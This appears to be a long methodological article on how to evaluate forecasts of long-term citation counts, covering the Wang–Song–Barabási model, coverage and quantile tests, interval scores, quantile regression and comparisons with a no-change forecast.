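| High outcome ÷ middle outcome | Share more than two standard deviations from the most likely count | Approximate number out of 4,492 |
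|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 7.0% | 320 |
| 1.65 | 8.5% | 380 |
| 2.7 | 6.1% | 270 |
| 4.5 | 2.7% | 120 |

In all four rows, nearly all the papers outside the envelope received more citations than expected. As the spread grows, the share of papers outside first rises, because the long tail reaches further above the most likely count. It then falls, because a few very large possible counts inflate the standard deviation, which widens the envelope to include almost all other counts.

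So 292 misses could come from perfectly calibrated forecasts with a moderate skew, or from envelopes that are too narrow for some papers and too wide for others. The comparison with 204 rules out a gross failure, such as a miss rate of 30%, but doesn't show whether the envelopes are calibrated. A better check would use ranges with a stated probability, taken directly from each forecast's distribution.

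### The rival curves

The logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves did far worse on the same measure. Wang et al. found that with ten years of training data, more than half of the papers (over 2,246) had a z30 above 2 under each curve, because the actual counts were much higher than the forecasts. The Wang–Song–Barabási model had 292 such papers.

Part of this gap must come from worse forecasts, because the three curves predict too few citations in later decades. But whether a low forecast counts as a miss also depends on its standard deviation. In the earlier example, where all the curves passed through the same early counts, the Gompertz forecast for age thirty was 120 citations too low, so its score is above 2 only if its standard deviation is below 60. The limit is 84 for the logistic curve and about 72 for the Bass curve.

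The logistic, Bass and Gompertz formulas do not supply a standard deviation, so anyone testing their envelopes has to add a method for calculating one. If that method understates the uncertainty, as least squares on cumulative counts tends to do, the envelope will be too narrow to contain a paper's actual citation count even when the forecast is only moderately wrong.

Multiplying all of a rival model's standard deviations by a large enough number would raise its coverage to 93.5%, matching the Wang–Song–Barabási model, without making its forecasts more accurate. The result is therefore good evidence that the rivals' forecasts were too low and their stated ranges too narrow, but it does not measure how much each problem contributed.

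### Coverage and width

Any model can get full coverage if its ranges are wide enough, as Ann did in the first section with ranges of 0 to 1,000. But the text of the article doesn't give an average width for the 4,492 envelopes.

Uncertain parameters widen the envelope, so a very bad forecast can still count as a success. Suppose the paper whose two possible ageing curves gave 176 and 820 citations ends up with 700. The most likely forecast, 176, was too low by a factor of four, but the score is at most (700 − 176)/315, or about 1.7, so the paper counts as a success. If the forecast has infinite variance, which is possible without a prior, every outcome has a score of zero.

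Forecasts that are too high have a further advantage. A paper's count cannot fall below its count at the end of training, so the worst possible overestimate occurs when the paper is never cited again. Its score is then

(most likely count − count at the end of training) / standard deviation

If this value is below 2, the paper cannot fall below the envelope. For the paper with 52 citations and a known ageing curve, the value is (147 − 52)/25 = 3.8, so an overestimate can still count as a miss. When the ageing curve is uncertain, the value is at most (176 − 52)/315 = 0.4, so no overestimate can count as a miss.

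A replication by Jian Wang, Mei and Hicks suggests that this problem occurs in practice. They found that 14.75% of papers had estimates of μ above 5 and λ above 10, and the forecast errors for these papers were enormous. If time is in years, a μ above 5 means an impact time of more than 148 years, and a λ above 10 means an ultimate impact of more than 660,000 citations.

If the original analysis produced such estimates equally often, more papers had absurd parameters than fell outside the envelope, and over half of the papers with absurd parameters must have counted as successes. This is only a possibility, because the two analyses may have fitted the model differently. But an estimate as extreme as λ = 10 usually comes with a huge uncertainty, which makes the envelope so wide that the paper can stay inside it even when the forecast is bad.

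### Which papers fall outside

Coverage gives every paper the same weight. With 292 misses, it would be 93.5% whether the misses were scattered evenly across the sample or consisted of all 225 of the most-cited papers (the top 5%) and 67 others. A committee looking for exceptional papers would find the model quite helpful if the misses were scattered evenly, but useless if they included the entire top 5%.

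Misses are likely to be more common among the most-cited papers, because their early citations understate their later counts and a prior on λ pulls estimates for exceptional papers towards the average. Coverage does not measure the size of a miss either. If the envelope is 97 to 197, final counts of 198 and 884 each add one miss to the total, although their scores are about 2 and 29.

But breaking coverage down by final count would exaggerate the problem. Papers with very high final counts include many that did better than anyone could have expected, so even a perfectly calibrated method would miss a larger share of them. A fair comparison uses groups that a forecaster could have identified in advance, such as papers with 10 to 19 citations after five years and papers with more than 50.

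### The papers left out

Coverage for the papers that the cutoff excludes could be higher or lower than 93.5%, depending on how the forecaster estimates λ.

Maximum likelihood estimates λ as zero for a paper with no citations. If the forecaster ignores the uncertainty in that estimate, the forecast's standard deviation is also zero, so a single later citation puts the paper infinitely many standard deviations from the forecast and outside its envelope.

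With the prior from Shen and colleagues, the envelope easily contains papers with few citations. A paper with two citations after five years, on the same ageing curve as before, has a most likely count of 6 at age thirty and a standard deviation of about 3. Its score is only about 1.2 even if nobody cites it again, and it leaves the envelope only if it reaches 13 citations or more. Including thousands of such papers might well raise the coverage, but the higher figure would be little evidence of how well the model forecasts papers that people care about.

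The cutoff also affects the papers just above it. Some papers with ten or eleven early citations were lucky, and similar papers with worse luck are not in the sample. The lucky ones will tend to receive fewer later citations than their early counts suggest, so a model without a prior will tend to overestimate them. The number that fall outside the envelope again depends on its width.

### Papers that miss together

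The 4,492 papers in the sample come from a single decade and, according to Shen and colleagues' list of the journals' dates, from just three journals: *Physical Review*, *Physical Review Letters* and *Reviews of Modern Physics*. They may therefore not be independent, in which case the standard error of the 93.5% coverage could be larger than the roughly 0.4 percentage points calculated by assuming independence.

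The same events can affect many papers in a field. After the discovery of high-temperature superconductivity in 1986, physicists began citing older papers on superconductivity again, and many forecasts became too low at once. Growth in the number of physics articles affects every paper in the sample, so an error in how the model handles that growth would shift all 4,492 forecasts in the same direction.

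Even weak dependence between papers greatly increases the standard error in a sample this large. If the misses of any two papers had a correlation of just 0.01, the 4,492 papers would provide about as much information on coverage as 98 independent ones. The standard error would rise from 0.4 to about 2.5 percentage points, and the gap between 93.5% and 95.45% would no longer be surprising. The true correlation is unknown, but it is probably higher for two papers on superconductivity than for one on superconductivity and one on particle physics.

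Adding more papers from the 1960s would hardly help, because they would share the same history. Papers from another decade, such as the 1970s, would be more informative because their forecasts cover a period with different growth and different discoveries. The corpus runs to 2010, so papers from the 1970s had also reached age thirty.

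## Quantile checks and what they can show

Wang et al. also tested the forecasts alone, without the ranges used in the envelope test, on the same 4,492 papers. They compared each paper's most likely citation count at age thirty with its actual count and sorted the papers into groups. For each group they drew a bar from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the forecasts. A group passes if its bar crosses the line where the forecast equals the actual count.

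Wang et al. report that the Wang–Song–Barabási model passed with both five and ten years of training. The logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves failed in both cases because their forecasts were too low.

### A test of bias in groups

A group passes if no more than three-quarters of its forecasts are too low and no more than three-quarters are too high. This is a reasonable check for bias, meaning a tendency to err in one direction. But it doesn't use the standard deviations that come with the forecasts, so a forecaster who gave no estimate of uncertainty could pass.

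Noisy forecasts pass more easily than precise ones. Suppose every paper in a group ends up with 100 citations, and the forecasts range from 80 to 98. The forecasts are all fairly close, but the group fails because they are all too low. If we then double or halve each forecast at random, about half will fall between 160 and 196, and the rest between 40 and 49. The bar now runs from about 45 to about 178, so the group passes, although every forecast is wrong by more than 50%.

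If the forecasts in a group follow a bell curve, the group passes when the average forecast is within about 0.67 standard deviations of the actual count. Forecasts from five years of data probably scatter more than forecasts from ten, which would make the five-year test easier to pass. Passing both tests doesn't mean the forecasts were equally good, and Wang et al. say accuracy visibly improved with ten years of data.

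Quartiles also hide absurdly high forecasts. If 15% of the forecasts in a group were absurdly high, the top of the bar would rise only to about the 88th percentile of the others, whether those high forecasts were in the thousands or the millions. Jian Wang, Mei and Hicks found extreme parameters for roughly 15% of the papers in their replication.

### Each paper's own range

A forecast distribution for a single paper has quartiles of its own. The forecaster gives the paper a 25% chance of ending below the lower one and a 25% chance of ending above the upper one. If the forecasts are calibrated, about half of all papers should fall inside their own 25% to 75% range. (The share is slightly higher in practice, because citation counts are whole numbers and can land exactly on a quartile.)

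The group test and this individual test can give opposite results. In the table, two forecasters each predict the citation counts of four papers, each of which ends up with 100.

| | Most likely counts | Each paper's 25% to 75% range | Group test | Papers inside their own range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erin | 60, 80, 120, 140 | 55–65, 75–85, 115–125, 135–145 | Pass | 0 of 4 |
| Felix | 90, 92, 94, 96 | 70–105, 75–102, 85–99, 88–98 | Fail | 2 of 4 |

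Erin passes the group test because her errors fall on both sides of 100, but she is far too confident about every paper. Felix is slightly too low each time, but half of the papers still fall inside his ranges.

Widening the ranges doesn't help a forecaster pass the individual test, because more than half of the papers would then fall inside them. The test also covers the middle of the forecast distribution, whereas the 93.5% result concerns only its outer edges. The 2013 article doesn't give the share of papers that fall inside their own 25% to 75% range.

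### Grouping by the actual count

The quartile plot has a further problem if it groups papers with similar actual counts. In Wang et al.'s first version, each graph's horizontal axis is labelled "real" and its vertical axis "predicted", and the bars show the spread of predictions within each group. The groups must therefore be based on actual counts at age thirty, which nobody knew when the training period ended.

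This kind of grouping makes even a perfectly calibrated forecast look biased. Suppose 1,000 papers have identical early records, and each has a 10% chance of reaching 200 citations and a 90% chance of reaching 20. A forecaster who knows these odds predicts the mean for every paper, which is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 20 = 38 citations.

| Group | Papers | Average forecast | Average actual count |
|---|---|---|---|
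| Papers that reached 200 | 100 | 38 | 200 |
| Papers that reached 20 | 900 | 38 | 20 |
| Papers with a forecast of 38 | 1,000 | 38 | 38 |

When papers are grouped by their forecasts, the forecasts were right on average, and no one could have made better ones from the same information. The same forecasts look far too low for the most-cited papers and too high for the rest when papers are grouped by the citations they actually received.

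In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) describe how a forecaster who is judged only after extreme events does better by always predicting extremes than by being honest. They simulated 10,000 outcomes in which a third of the variance was predictable. One forecaster knew the predictable part exactly and used it as the forecast, while an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. The average error was 0.64 for the first forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Among the top 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35.

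In this simulation, the best possible forecasts for cases with a given outcome average only a third of that outcome, because only a third of the variance is predictable. When most of the variance is predictable, the effect is small and the better forecaster scores better even on extreme cases. Forecasts of total citations at age thirty are somewhat less affected, because the total includes citations from the training period. The effect should be stronger with five years of training than with ten.

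A similar effect occurs at the bottom of the scale. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of groceries that sell no units on a particular day. Sales forecasts are never negative, so the forecasts for these items were either exactly right or too high. Likewise, any forecast of further citations is too high for papers that nobody cites again after the training period.

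A calibrated model's bars should therefore be too low for the most-cited papers in the 2013 plot and too high for the least-cited. The Wang–Song–Barabási model passed anyway. The shift may have been small compared with the length of the bars, or the model's forecasts for promising papers may have been too high, which would cancel the shift at the top. We can't tell from the plot which explanation is right.

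The failure of the logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves is more informative. Wang et al. say that these curves always missed the quartile range and systematically underestimated citations. Grouping papers by actual citation count can make forecasts look too low for the most-cited papers, but it makes them look too high for the least-cited. If the curves also underestimated citations in the low-count groups, they were biased.

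The same caution applies to two other findings, because both concern papers chosen by their outcome. Wang et al. found that papers with 400 or more citations at age thirty had surprisingly few at age two, but ordinary luck in later years would produce some of that shortfall. Reia and Fontanari call forecasts "highly inaccurate" for papers that are highly cited after fifty years. A committee has to choose among papers whose outcomes are still unknown, so it needs to know how often papers with high forecasts succeed.

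Tichy recommends grouping cases by their forecast and comparing the average outcome in each group with the average forecast. For citations, the forecast used in this comparison must be the average of each forecast distribution, not the most likely count, which is usually lower than the average. In a lognormal distribution whose 84th percentile is 1.65 times its median, about 31% of outcomes fall below the most likely count, so even calibrated forecasts of that count would usually be too low.

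### Checking the whole distribution

The probability integral transform, or PIT, extends the individual test from one range to the entire forecast distribution. A paper's PIT value is the probability that the forecast gave to a citation count no higher than the actual one. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the values should fall between 0 and 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, so their histogram should be flat.

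Departures from flatness indicate what is wrong:

- A U shape means that too many outcomes fell in the tails, so the ranges are too narrow.
- A hump in the middle means that the ranges are too wide.
- A pile of values near 1 means that the forecasts are too low.
- A pile near 0 means that they are too high.

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) mistakenly swaps the last two but gives a good example of a hump. It compares two models that forecast flu a week ahead. Hardly any outcomes fell in the lowest or highest tenth of one model's distributions, so those distributions were too wide.

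PIT values need an adjustment for counts because, according to *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, they are not uniform even when the forecasts are ideal. For example, if a forecaster gives a paper a 30% chance of no further citations, the lowest possible PIT value is 0.30, so the paper can never contribute to the first few bars of the histogram.

One remedy is to spread each paper over the range of probability that its count covers, as *Changing contribution of a shared neighbourhood pattern* (2026) did for counts of reported violence in Medellín. If the paper gets one further citation, its count covers the range from 0.30 to 0.55, so it adds 0.4 of a paper to the bar from 0.3 to 0.4, 0.4 to the next bar, and 0.2 to the bar from 0.5 to 0.6. The adjustment matters less for well-cited papers because each count covers a narrower range. If a forecast has a standard deviation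 of 25 citations, for example, no single count has a probability much above 1.6%.

A histogram can be flat even when the forecasts have errors that cancel out. If the forecasts are too low for papers with fifty early citations and too high for papers with ten, the combined histogram may still look flat. Separate histograms for papers with different early counts would reveal these errors. Like coverage, the histogram doesn't measure sharpness.

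### Scoring a wide range and a narrow one

A score can reward calibration and sharpness together. The pinball loss does this for one quantile at a time. If q is the forecast for the quantile at level p and y is the actual count, the loss is

p(y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − p)(q − y) if y is below q.

For the 75% quantile, each citation above the forecast adds 0.75 to the loss, and each citation below it adds 0.25. In general, raising the forecast q of the p quantile by one citation lowers the loss by p if the count turns out higher and raises it by 1 − p if the count turns out lower. These changes balance on average when the chance of a lower count is p, so a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by giving the true quantile.

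The interval score applies the same idea to a range. For a range from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the actual count misses the range)

and lower scores are better. For a 50% range, α is 0.5 and each citation outside the range costs four points. The score is then exactly four times the sum of the pinball losses for the 25% and 75% quantiles.

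Suppose one forecaster gives a paper a 50% range of 100 to 200 citations, and another gives 140 to 160. If the paper ends with 170, the wide range scores 100 and the narrow one scores 20 + 4 × 10 = 60, so the narrow range has the better score even though it missed. If the paper ends with 220, the wide range has the better score, with 100 + 4 × 20 = 180 against 20 + 4 × 60 = 260 for the narrow one.

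The averages over many papers depend on how the citation counts are distributed. The table assumes a bell curve centred on 150 with a standard deviation of 25, and includes the correct 50% range for comparison.

| Stated 50% range | Width | Coverage | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 95% | 102 |
| 133 to 167 | 34 | 50% | 64 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 31% | 66 |

The correct range scores best, and the wide range scores by far the worst despite its 95% coverage. The narrow range scores almost as well as the correct one, even though it contains only 31% of the counts. It makes sense to report both score and coverage, because the score is good at detecting ranges that are much too wide but coverage is better at detecting this degree of overconfidence.

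Bracher and colleagues describe a weighted interval score that combines several prediction ranges. It can be split into a part for width and penalties for forecasts that are too high or too low. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasts from wastewater, calls it the de facto standard in epidemiological forecasting. The score would have helped explain the rivals' poor coverage in the 2013 comparison.

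Scores measured in citations depend heavily on the most-cited papers, because missing a range by 10% adds a far larger penalty at 2,000 citations than at 50. Scoring the logarithm of the count instead gives equal weight to equal percentage errors.

A committee that cares mainly about top papers can emphasise them without selecting papers by outcome. The method that Lerch and colleagues discuss takes the forecast probability that a count will be no higher than some threshold, squares the difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the count was no higher, 0 if it was), and adds up the results over many thresholds. To emphasise top papers, one uses only thresholds above, say, 200 citations. Every paper still receives a score, so a forecaster who predicts high counts for every paper is penalised for the false alarms. In the simulation, this method returned the extremist to last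 place, with a score of 0.575 against 0.018 for the forecaster who knew the predictable part.

### Quantile regression from one year of citations

Stegehuis, Litvak and Waltman (2015), in *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications*, forecast quantiles directly. They estimated how citation counts were distributed across many similar papers, rather than fitting a curve to each paper's citation history. Their method needs only one or two years of citations, whereas Wang et al. used at least five.

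They used two predictors, the journal's impact factor and the paper's early citations, c₁, received by the end of the year after publication. They rejected page counts and reference counts because authors can easily inflate them. They also rejected the authors' past citations, because rewarding researchers for predicted success would then favour those who had already succeeded.

The main data were 56,207 physics articles and reviews from 1984 in the Web of Science, with self-citations excluded. Citations received by the end of 1985 counted as early, and those from January 1986 to December 2013 were the ones to be predicted. A paper published in January 1984 therefore had almost two years to collect early citations, while one published in December had little more than one. The model does not account for this difference.

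The predicted count at quantile p is

q(p) = C × IF^β × (c₁ + 0.5)^γ

where IF is the impact factor. C, β and γ have separate values for each quantile. Adding 0.5 prevents a paper with no early citations from getting a forecast of zero. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight-line relationship:

ln q(p) = ln C + β ln IF + γ ln(c₁ + 0.5)

Stegehuis and colleagues chose the parameter values that minimise the total pinball loss on the logarithms of the later counts, for quantiles from 50% to 99%. If γ were 0.5, for example, a paper with four early citations would have a predicted quantile √(4.5/1.5), or about 1.7, times that of a paper with one early citation in the same journal.

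#### What the fits showed

To check the fit, they grouped papers with the same number of early citations and nearly the same impact factor, then compared the predicted quantiles with the actual ones. Both predictors are known in advance, so this grouping avoids the forecaster's dilemma. For groups of at least 500 papers, the fit was excellent at the 50% and 80% quantiles, with more outliers at 95%. Smaller groups fitted less well, as expected, because their actual quantiles are noisier.

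The model needed both the impact factor and early citations as predictors. For papers in a journal with an impact factor of 2.5, the model with the impact factor alone gave a median that was too high if they had no early citations and too low if they had five. With early citations alone, the model did poorly for journals with very low or very high impact factors.

Both β and γ shrink at higher quantiles, which suggests that early information is less useful to a committee for predicting a paper's best plausible outcome than for predicting its median one. Stegehuis and colleagues conclude that the two predictors have less influence on highly cited papers, but a high quantile means a high count compared with papers that had the same predictors. A paper from a little-known journal can therefore be at its 95% quantile with a modest total.

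The counts also had a heavier upper tail than a lognormal distribution, so a range of two standard deviations describes them badly. Above about the 95% quantile they followed a Pareto distribution, in which the share of papers with more than x citations is proportional to x^(−α), where α is now the steepness of the tail. The 99% quantile is then 5^(1/α) times the 95% quantile, because a fifth as many papers lie above it. If α were 2, a paper with a 95% quantile of 100 citations would have a 99% quantile of about 224.

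#### The test on later papers

Quantile regression, by construction, puts about the right share of papers below each predicted quantile in the data used for fitting, so good coverage in that data is little evidence that the model forecasts well. Stegehuis and colleagues therefore fitted the model to physics papers from 1990, with citations through 2000, and applied it to papers from 2000, with citations through 2010.

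Only about 43% of the later papers had fewer citations than their predicted median, instead of the expected 50%, so the forecasts were too low. Stegehuis and colleagues attribute this mainly to longer reference lists. They divided every predictor and every later citation count by its average for papers from the same year. After this adjustment, the quantiles fitted the papers from 2000 as well as those from 1990.

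This is good evidence that growth in citations caused the bias, but a forecaster in 2001 could not have made the whole adjustment. The predictions are multiples of the average ten-year count for papers from 2000, and that average was unknown until the end of 2010. These multiples are enough to rank papers from the same year, but to predict an actual number of citations, the forecaster must also predict how much the average will grow.

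The published check on the papers from 2000 also pools all of them. A forecaster who ignored early citations and impact factor, and gave every paper the same distribution scaled to the right average, might have passed it too. The finer check, which grouped papers by those two predictors, used the papers from 1984 that the model had been fitted to. Running it on the papers from 2000, and reporting the pinball loss of their forecasts, would have shown how much the predictors improve a real forecast.

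## Comparison with assuming no further citations

In a July 2014 comment in *Science*, Jian Wang, Mei and Hicks argued from their replication that the Wang–Song–Barabási model predicts long-term citations less accurately than the no-change forecast, "simply using short-term citations". The model's errors were enormous for the 14.75% of papers with a μ above 5 and a λ above 10.

*Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, the model developers' reply in the same issue, attributed the errors to overfitting, which standard remedies such as a prior can avoid. It also said that the model can identify the papers at risk and that it beats the naive approach with or without a prior.

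### How a λ above 10 arises

The comment's μ must be in years. In days, its upper limit of 5 would mean an impact time of only 148 days, and Wang et al.'s example, with a μ of 7.38, would exceed it. The limits therefore correspond to an impact time of 148 years and an ultimate impact of about 660,000 citations, about 200 times the count for the most-cited *Physical Review* paper in Redner's data.

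Quite ordinary citation histories can lead to such estimates. Both of the invented papers below have 52 citations after five years.

| | λ = 10, μ = 5, σ = 2.65 | λ = 30, μ = 5, σ = 1.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 3 |
| 2 years | 20 | 10 |
| 3 years | 31 | 21 |
| 4 years | 41 | 34 |
| 5 years | 52 | 52 |
| 30 years | 431 | about 10,000 |
| No limit | about 660,000 | about 320 trillion |

The first paper gets about ten citations every year, which would add up to about 300 by age thirty. Its forecast for that age is high by comparison but not absurd, and nearly all of the 660,000 predicted citations would come later. The second paper goes from three citations in its first year to 18 in its fifth, and the model extrapolates that rise to about three times the *Physical Review* record. The size of the error at age thirty therefore depends on how steeply citations were rising, as well as on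 whether λ is above 10.

The reply's point about identifying papers at risk is reasonable, because a forecaster can see that a fitted λ of 30 is absurd without waiting for the outcome. One simple safeguard would be to use the no-change forecast whenever λ exceeds 10. But the rising citations that produce a high λ are also what a committee hopes to find in a five-year-old paper, so the safeguard would forecast no change for some of the most promising candidates.

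### How both sides could be right

The abstracts of the comment and the reply name no error measure, so the two sides may have used different ones. But the reply describes the errors in the comment as "large mean prediction errors", and using a mean matters a great deal here.

Suppose the model's forecasts are 10% off for 85 papers and a hundred times too high for the other 15, while the no-change forecast is 30% too low for all 100.

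| | Model | Model, with no change for the 15 papers | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1,494% | 13% | 30% |
| Median error | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Papers with an error of at most 10% | 85 | 85 | 0 |

On the average error, the model loses badly. On either of the other measures it wins easily, with the same forecasts.

Percentage errors also favor the no-change forecast because it is never too high. Its error therefore cannot exceed 100%, while the error of a model that overestimates has no upper limit. A forecast of a tenth of the actual count has an error of 90%, and a forecast of ten times the actual count has an error of 900%.

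A few very bad forecasts also distorted the average error that Shen and colleagues reported for the model without a prior. They called these forecasts "a handful", but 14.75% of even their smallest sample would be almost 300 papers, so the two analyses may have fitted the model differently.

Their experiments indirectly support the reply's claim that the model with a prior beats the no-change forecast. That forecast is a special case of the logarithmic regression they tested, in which the predicted count equals the early one. A fitted regression should usually do at least as well as this special case, and the model with the prior beat the regression on all three samples. The evidence is inconclusive because the regression did not minimize the percentage error used in the comparison. The claim that the model beats the no-change forecast even without a prior is harder to accept unless the measure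 gives little weight to extreme errors.

### Four shapes of citation history

Reia and Fontanari later tested the no-change forecast directly, citing the comment as their reason for including it. They trained each method on ten years of citations and forecast the count at age fifty. Their 4,669 papers were about a fifth of those the *Physical Review* family published from 1960 to 1968, and all had at least ten citations within five years.

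They divided each paper's cumulative citation count by its total at age fifty, which leaves only the shape of its history. They then sorted the shapes with K-means clustering, a method that finds a chosen number of average curves and assigns each paper to the nearest one. They settled on four classes because using fewer merged the late-cited papers into a neighboring class, and using more produced adjacent classes that looked much alike.

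| Class | Papers | Share of sample | Share of fifty-year citations received in the first two years | Method with the lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,686 | 36.1% | Over 50% | No change |
| 2 | 1,654 | 35.4% | 24% | Wang–Song–Barabási |
| 3 | 955 | 20.5% | 14% | Wang–Song–Barabási |
| 4 | 374 | 8.0% | 7% | Wang–Song–Barabási |

The sorting did not depend on how many citations a paper had, but papers in the slower classes ended up with more. The classes had similar counts at age two, but at ages ten and fifty the median rose from each class to the next. About 60% of the papers in class 4, or roughly 224, were in the most cited tenth of the sample at age fifty. They made up nearly half of that tenth, and the rest had more usual citation histories.

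### The epidemic and time-series models

The study included two other methods. One was the SIR model, which epidemiologists use to divide a population into people who are susceptible, infected or removed. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *A SIR epidemic model for citation dynamics*, had adapted it to citations. The susceptible papers, S, are those not yet written that might cite the article. The infected ones, I, have cited it and can still lead others to do so. Removed papers have cited it but no longer have any influence. The model has two rates:

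- New citations per month = βSI/N
- Change in I per month = βSI/N − γI

Here β is the persuasiveness of the influential papers, γ is the rate at which they lose their influence, and N is the combined number of susceptible and influential papers at the start. The article's citation count is the number of papers that have left the susceptible group. In this model, only citations from papers that are still influential help to attract new ones, whereas in preferential attachment every past citation does.

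The ratio β/γ is the number of new citations that one influential paper prompts when hardly anyone has cited the article. It must be above 1 for citations to take off. In an earlier test on 300 highly cited papers from 2000 to 2003, nearly all the ratios were very close to 1. For one of these papers, a pool of 42,000 potential citers, a β of 9.36 and a γ of 9.25 give a final total of 1,060 citations. Raising β by just 1% would increase that total to about 1,800. The SIR model is therefore as sensitive to small errors in its parameters as the Wang–Song–Barabási model is to errors in λ.

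The parameters are hard to take literally, though Reia and Fontanari treat them as informative about the research community. A γ of 9.25 per month means that a citing paper stays influential for about three days on average, too short a time for anyone to write another paper.

The SIR model also predicts few late citations. As the pool shrinks, each influential paper eventually prompts fewer than one new citation, and the number of influential papers then falls by a roughly constant percentage each month. For another of the 300 papers, with a final total of 166 citations, the fitted values imply that late citations fall by about 17% a year. This exponential decline resembles that of the Bass curve and helps to explain why the SIR model's forecasts were little better than assuming no further citations for the four papers that Reia and Fontanari plotted.

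The other method was ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), a general tool for forecasting any series of numbers. It predicts each year-to-year change from earlier changes and its own earlier errors. It uses no fixed curve and makes no assumptions about citations.

ARIMA fitted all fifty years of the plotted histories perfectly but had the worst forecast errors of the four methods in classes 1 and 2. The perfect fit is easy to achieve because ARIMA's fitted values are normally predictions one year ahead, each based on the actual counts up to the year before, and a cumulative count rarely changes much in a year. A forecast for age fifty has to cover forty years without new data. If ARIMA extends the growth of the first ten years, it will overshoot for papers that researchers soon stop citing, which probably explains its poor results in those two classes.

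### What the class results mean

Reia and Fontanari measured the average percentage error in papers' total citation counts at age fifty. The no-change forecast's error for a paper is exactly the share of its fifty-year citations that arrive after age ten. The classes are based on the same kind of share, so the no-change forecast was bound to do well in class 1, where papers collected most of their citations early, and badly in class 4.

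Its better performance in class 1 also doesn't help a forecaster because, as Reia and Fontanari point out, identifying a paper's class requires all fifty years of its citations. A forecaster would want to know each method's error over the whole sample, or in groups defined by the first ten years, such as papers with fewer citations in years six to ten than in years one to five. The study instead reports errors by class and by final citation count.

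The Wang–Song–Barabási model had clearly lower errors than the other three methods in classes 2, 3 and 4, which contain 2,983 papers. In class 1, its forecast for the one paper plotted was about as accurate as the no-change forecast. If that paper is typical of class 1, the model would probably have the lowest error over the whole sample.

In class 4, the model's average error was still about 40%. Papers in this class received only 7% of their citations in the first two years, and their average curve kept steepening until about year twenty. More than half of their citations therefore probably came after the training period, which would put the average error of the no-change forecast above 50%. The model did better than that, but its forecast for the plotted class 4 paper was good only in the short term. Previous tests had stopped at age thirty, and Reia and Fontanari found that the extra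 twenty years were needed to expose the failures in classes 3 and 4.

These results also bear on the 2014 exchange. If the model had given one of the 374 papers in class 4 a forecast a thousand times too high, that paper would have added 267 percentage points to the average. The average was 40%, so no forecast in that class was that far too high. Reia and Fontanari fitted the Wang–Song–Barabási formula directly and mention no prior, so a prior isn't always needed to prevent enormous errors. Ten years of data may have been enough, or the fitting program may have kept the parameters within reasonable limits.

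Reia and Fontanari conclude that citation counts are "essentially worthless as evaluative tools", because papers that end up highly cited do not stand out in their first years. Their evidence supports this for counts at age two but is weaker for counts at age ten, when the classes with more citations at age fifty already had higher medians. A method with an error of 40% can still help a committee if it ranks papers better than chance, which the study did not test.

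### Errors on totals and on new citations

Most of the errors quoted so far are percentages of a paper's total citations. That total includes citations received during the training period, which lowers every method's percentage error.

Suppose a paper has 50 citations at the end of training and 60 at the horizon. We can divide each forecast's error by either the 60 total citations or the 10 new ones.

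| Forecast | Error on the total | Error on new citations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (no change) | 17% | 100% |
| 55 | 8% | 50% |
| 57 | 5% | 30% |
| 65 | 8% | 50% |
| 70 | 17% | 100% |

The no-change forecast has an error of only 17%, even though it missed all 10 new citations. A model that forecast 20 new citations, twice the true number, would have the same error. Under the rule that Shen and colleagues used for accuracy, any forecast from 54 to 66 total citations counts as correct for this paper, which allows anything from 4 to 16 new citations.

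The error on new citations equals the error on the total divided by the share of the total that is new. If 60% of a paper's citations came after training, an error of 40% on the total is an error of 67% on the new citations. The no-change forecast would have errors of 60% on the total and 100% on the new citations.

Longer training reduces the error on totals even when a method gets no better at predicting new citations. The paper from earlier sections had 52 citations at age five, 107 at age ten and 176 at age thirty. A forecaster who always predicts half of the new citations would underestimate its total at age thirty by 35% after five years of training and by 20% after ten. Some of the improvement that Shen and colleagues found with longer training must come from this effect.

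Percentage errors on new citations have their own problem because the number of new citations can be very small. Suppose a model forecasts 106 citations for a paper that goes from 100 to 102, and 90 for a paper that goes from 50 to 100.

| | Model | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on totals | 7% | 26% |
| Average error on new citations | 110% | 100% |
| Sum of errors, in citations | 14 | 52 |

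The model is much better overall, but it does worse on the second measure because it predicted six new citations for a paper that got two. If a paper gets no new citations, the percentage cannot be calculated.

A better approach is to add up the model's errors, measured in citations, and divide by the same sum for the no-change forecast. The result here is 14/52, or 0.27, and any value below 1 means that the model is more accurate than the no-change forecast. The ratio is the same for total citations and new citations because the known citations cancel out. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes a related family of scaled errors, which Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler introduced in 2006. These usually divide by the naive method's one-step-ahead error during the training period. That error is a poor benchmark for a forecast decades ahead, so the no-change error at the same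 horizon makes more sense for citations.

The ratio also has a weakness, because a few highly cited papers can dominate both sums. Reporting it separately for groups of papers with similar citation counts at the end of training would remove much of this effect.

### The same flaw in career forecasts

Penner and colleagues found the same problem in forecasts of researchers' careers. They examined a published method for predicting the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Like a paper's total citations, the h-index cannot fall. The method based its predictions on a researcher's current h-index, number of papers, years since first publication, number of different journals published in and number of papers in leading journals.

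The method seemed to work very well for prominent physicists and biologists, accounting for about three-quarters of the variation in their h-index fifteen years ahead. Penner and colleagues then simulated careers by drawing each year's rise in the h-index at random from the rises in their data. The early years of a simulated career gave no information about how much the h-index would rise later, yet a simple regression appeared to predict the later h-index even better than the original method did for real researchers. They got high scores again when they shuffled the papers published in each year among the researchers.

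The method did much worse at predicting the increase in the h-index than at predicting its level. It did worse still for assistant professors and other young researchers, the people hiring committees most need to assess. Penner and colleagues recommend judging such methods by whether they rank candidates correctly.

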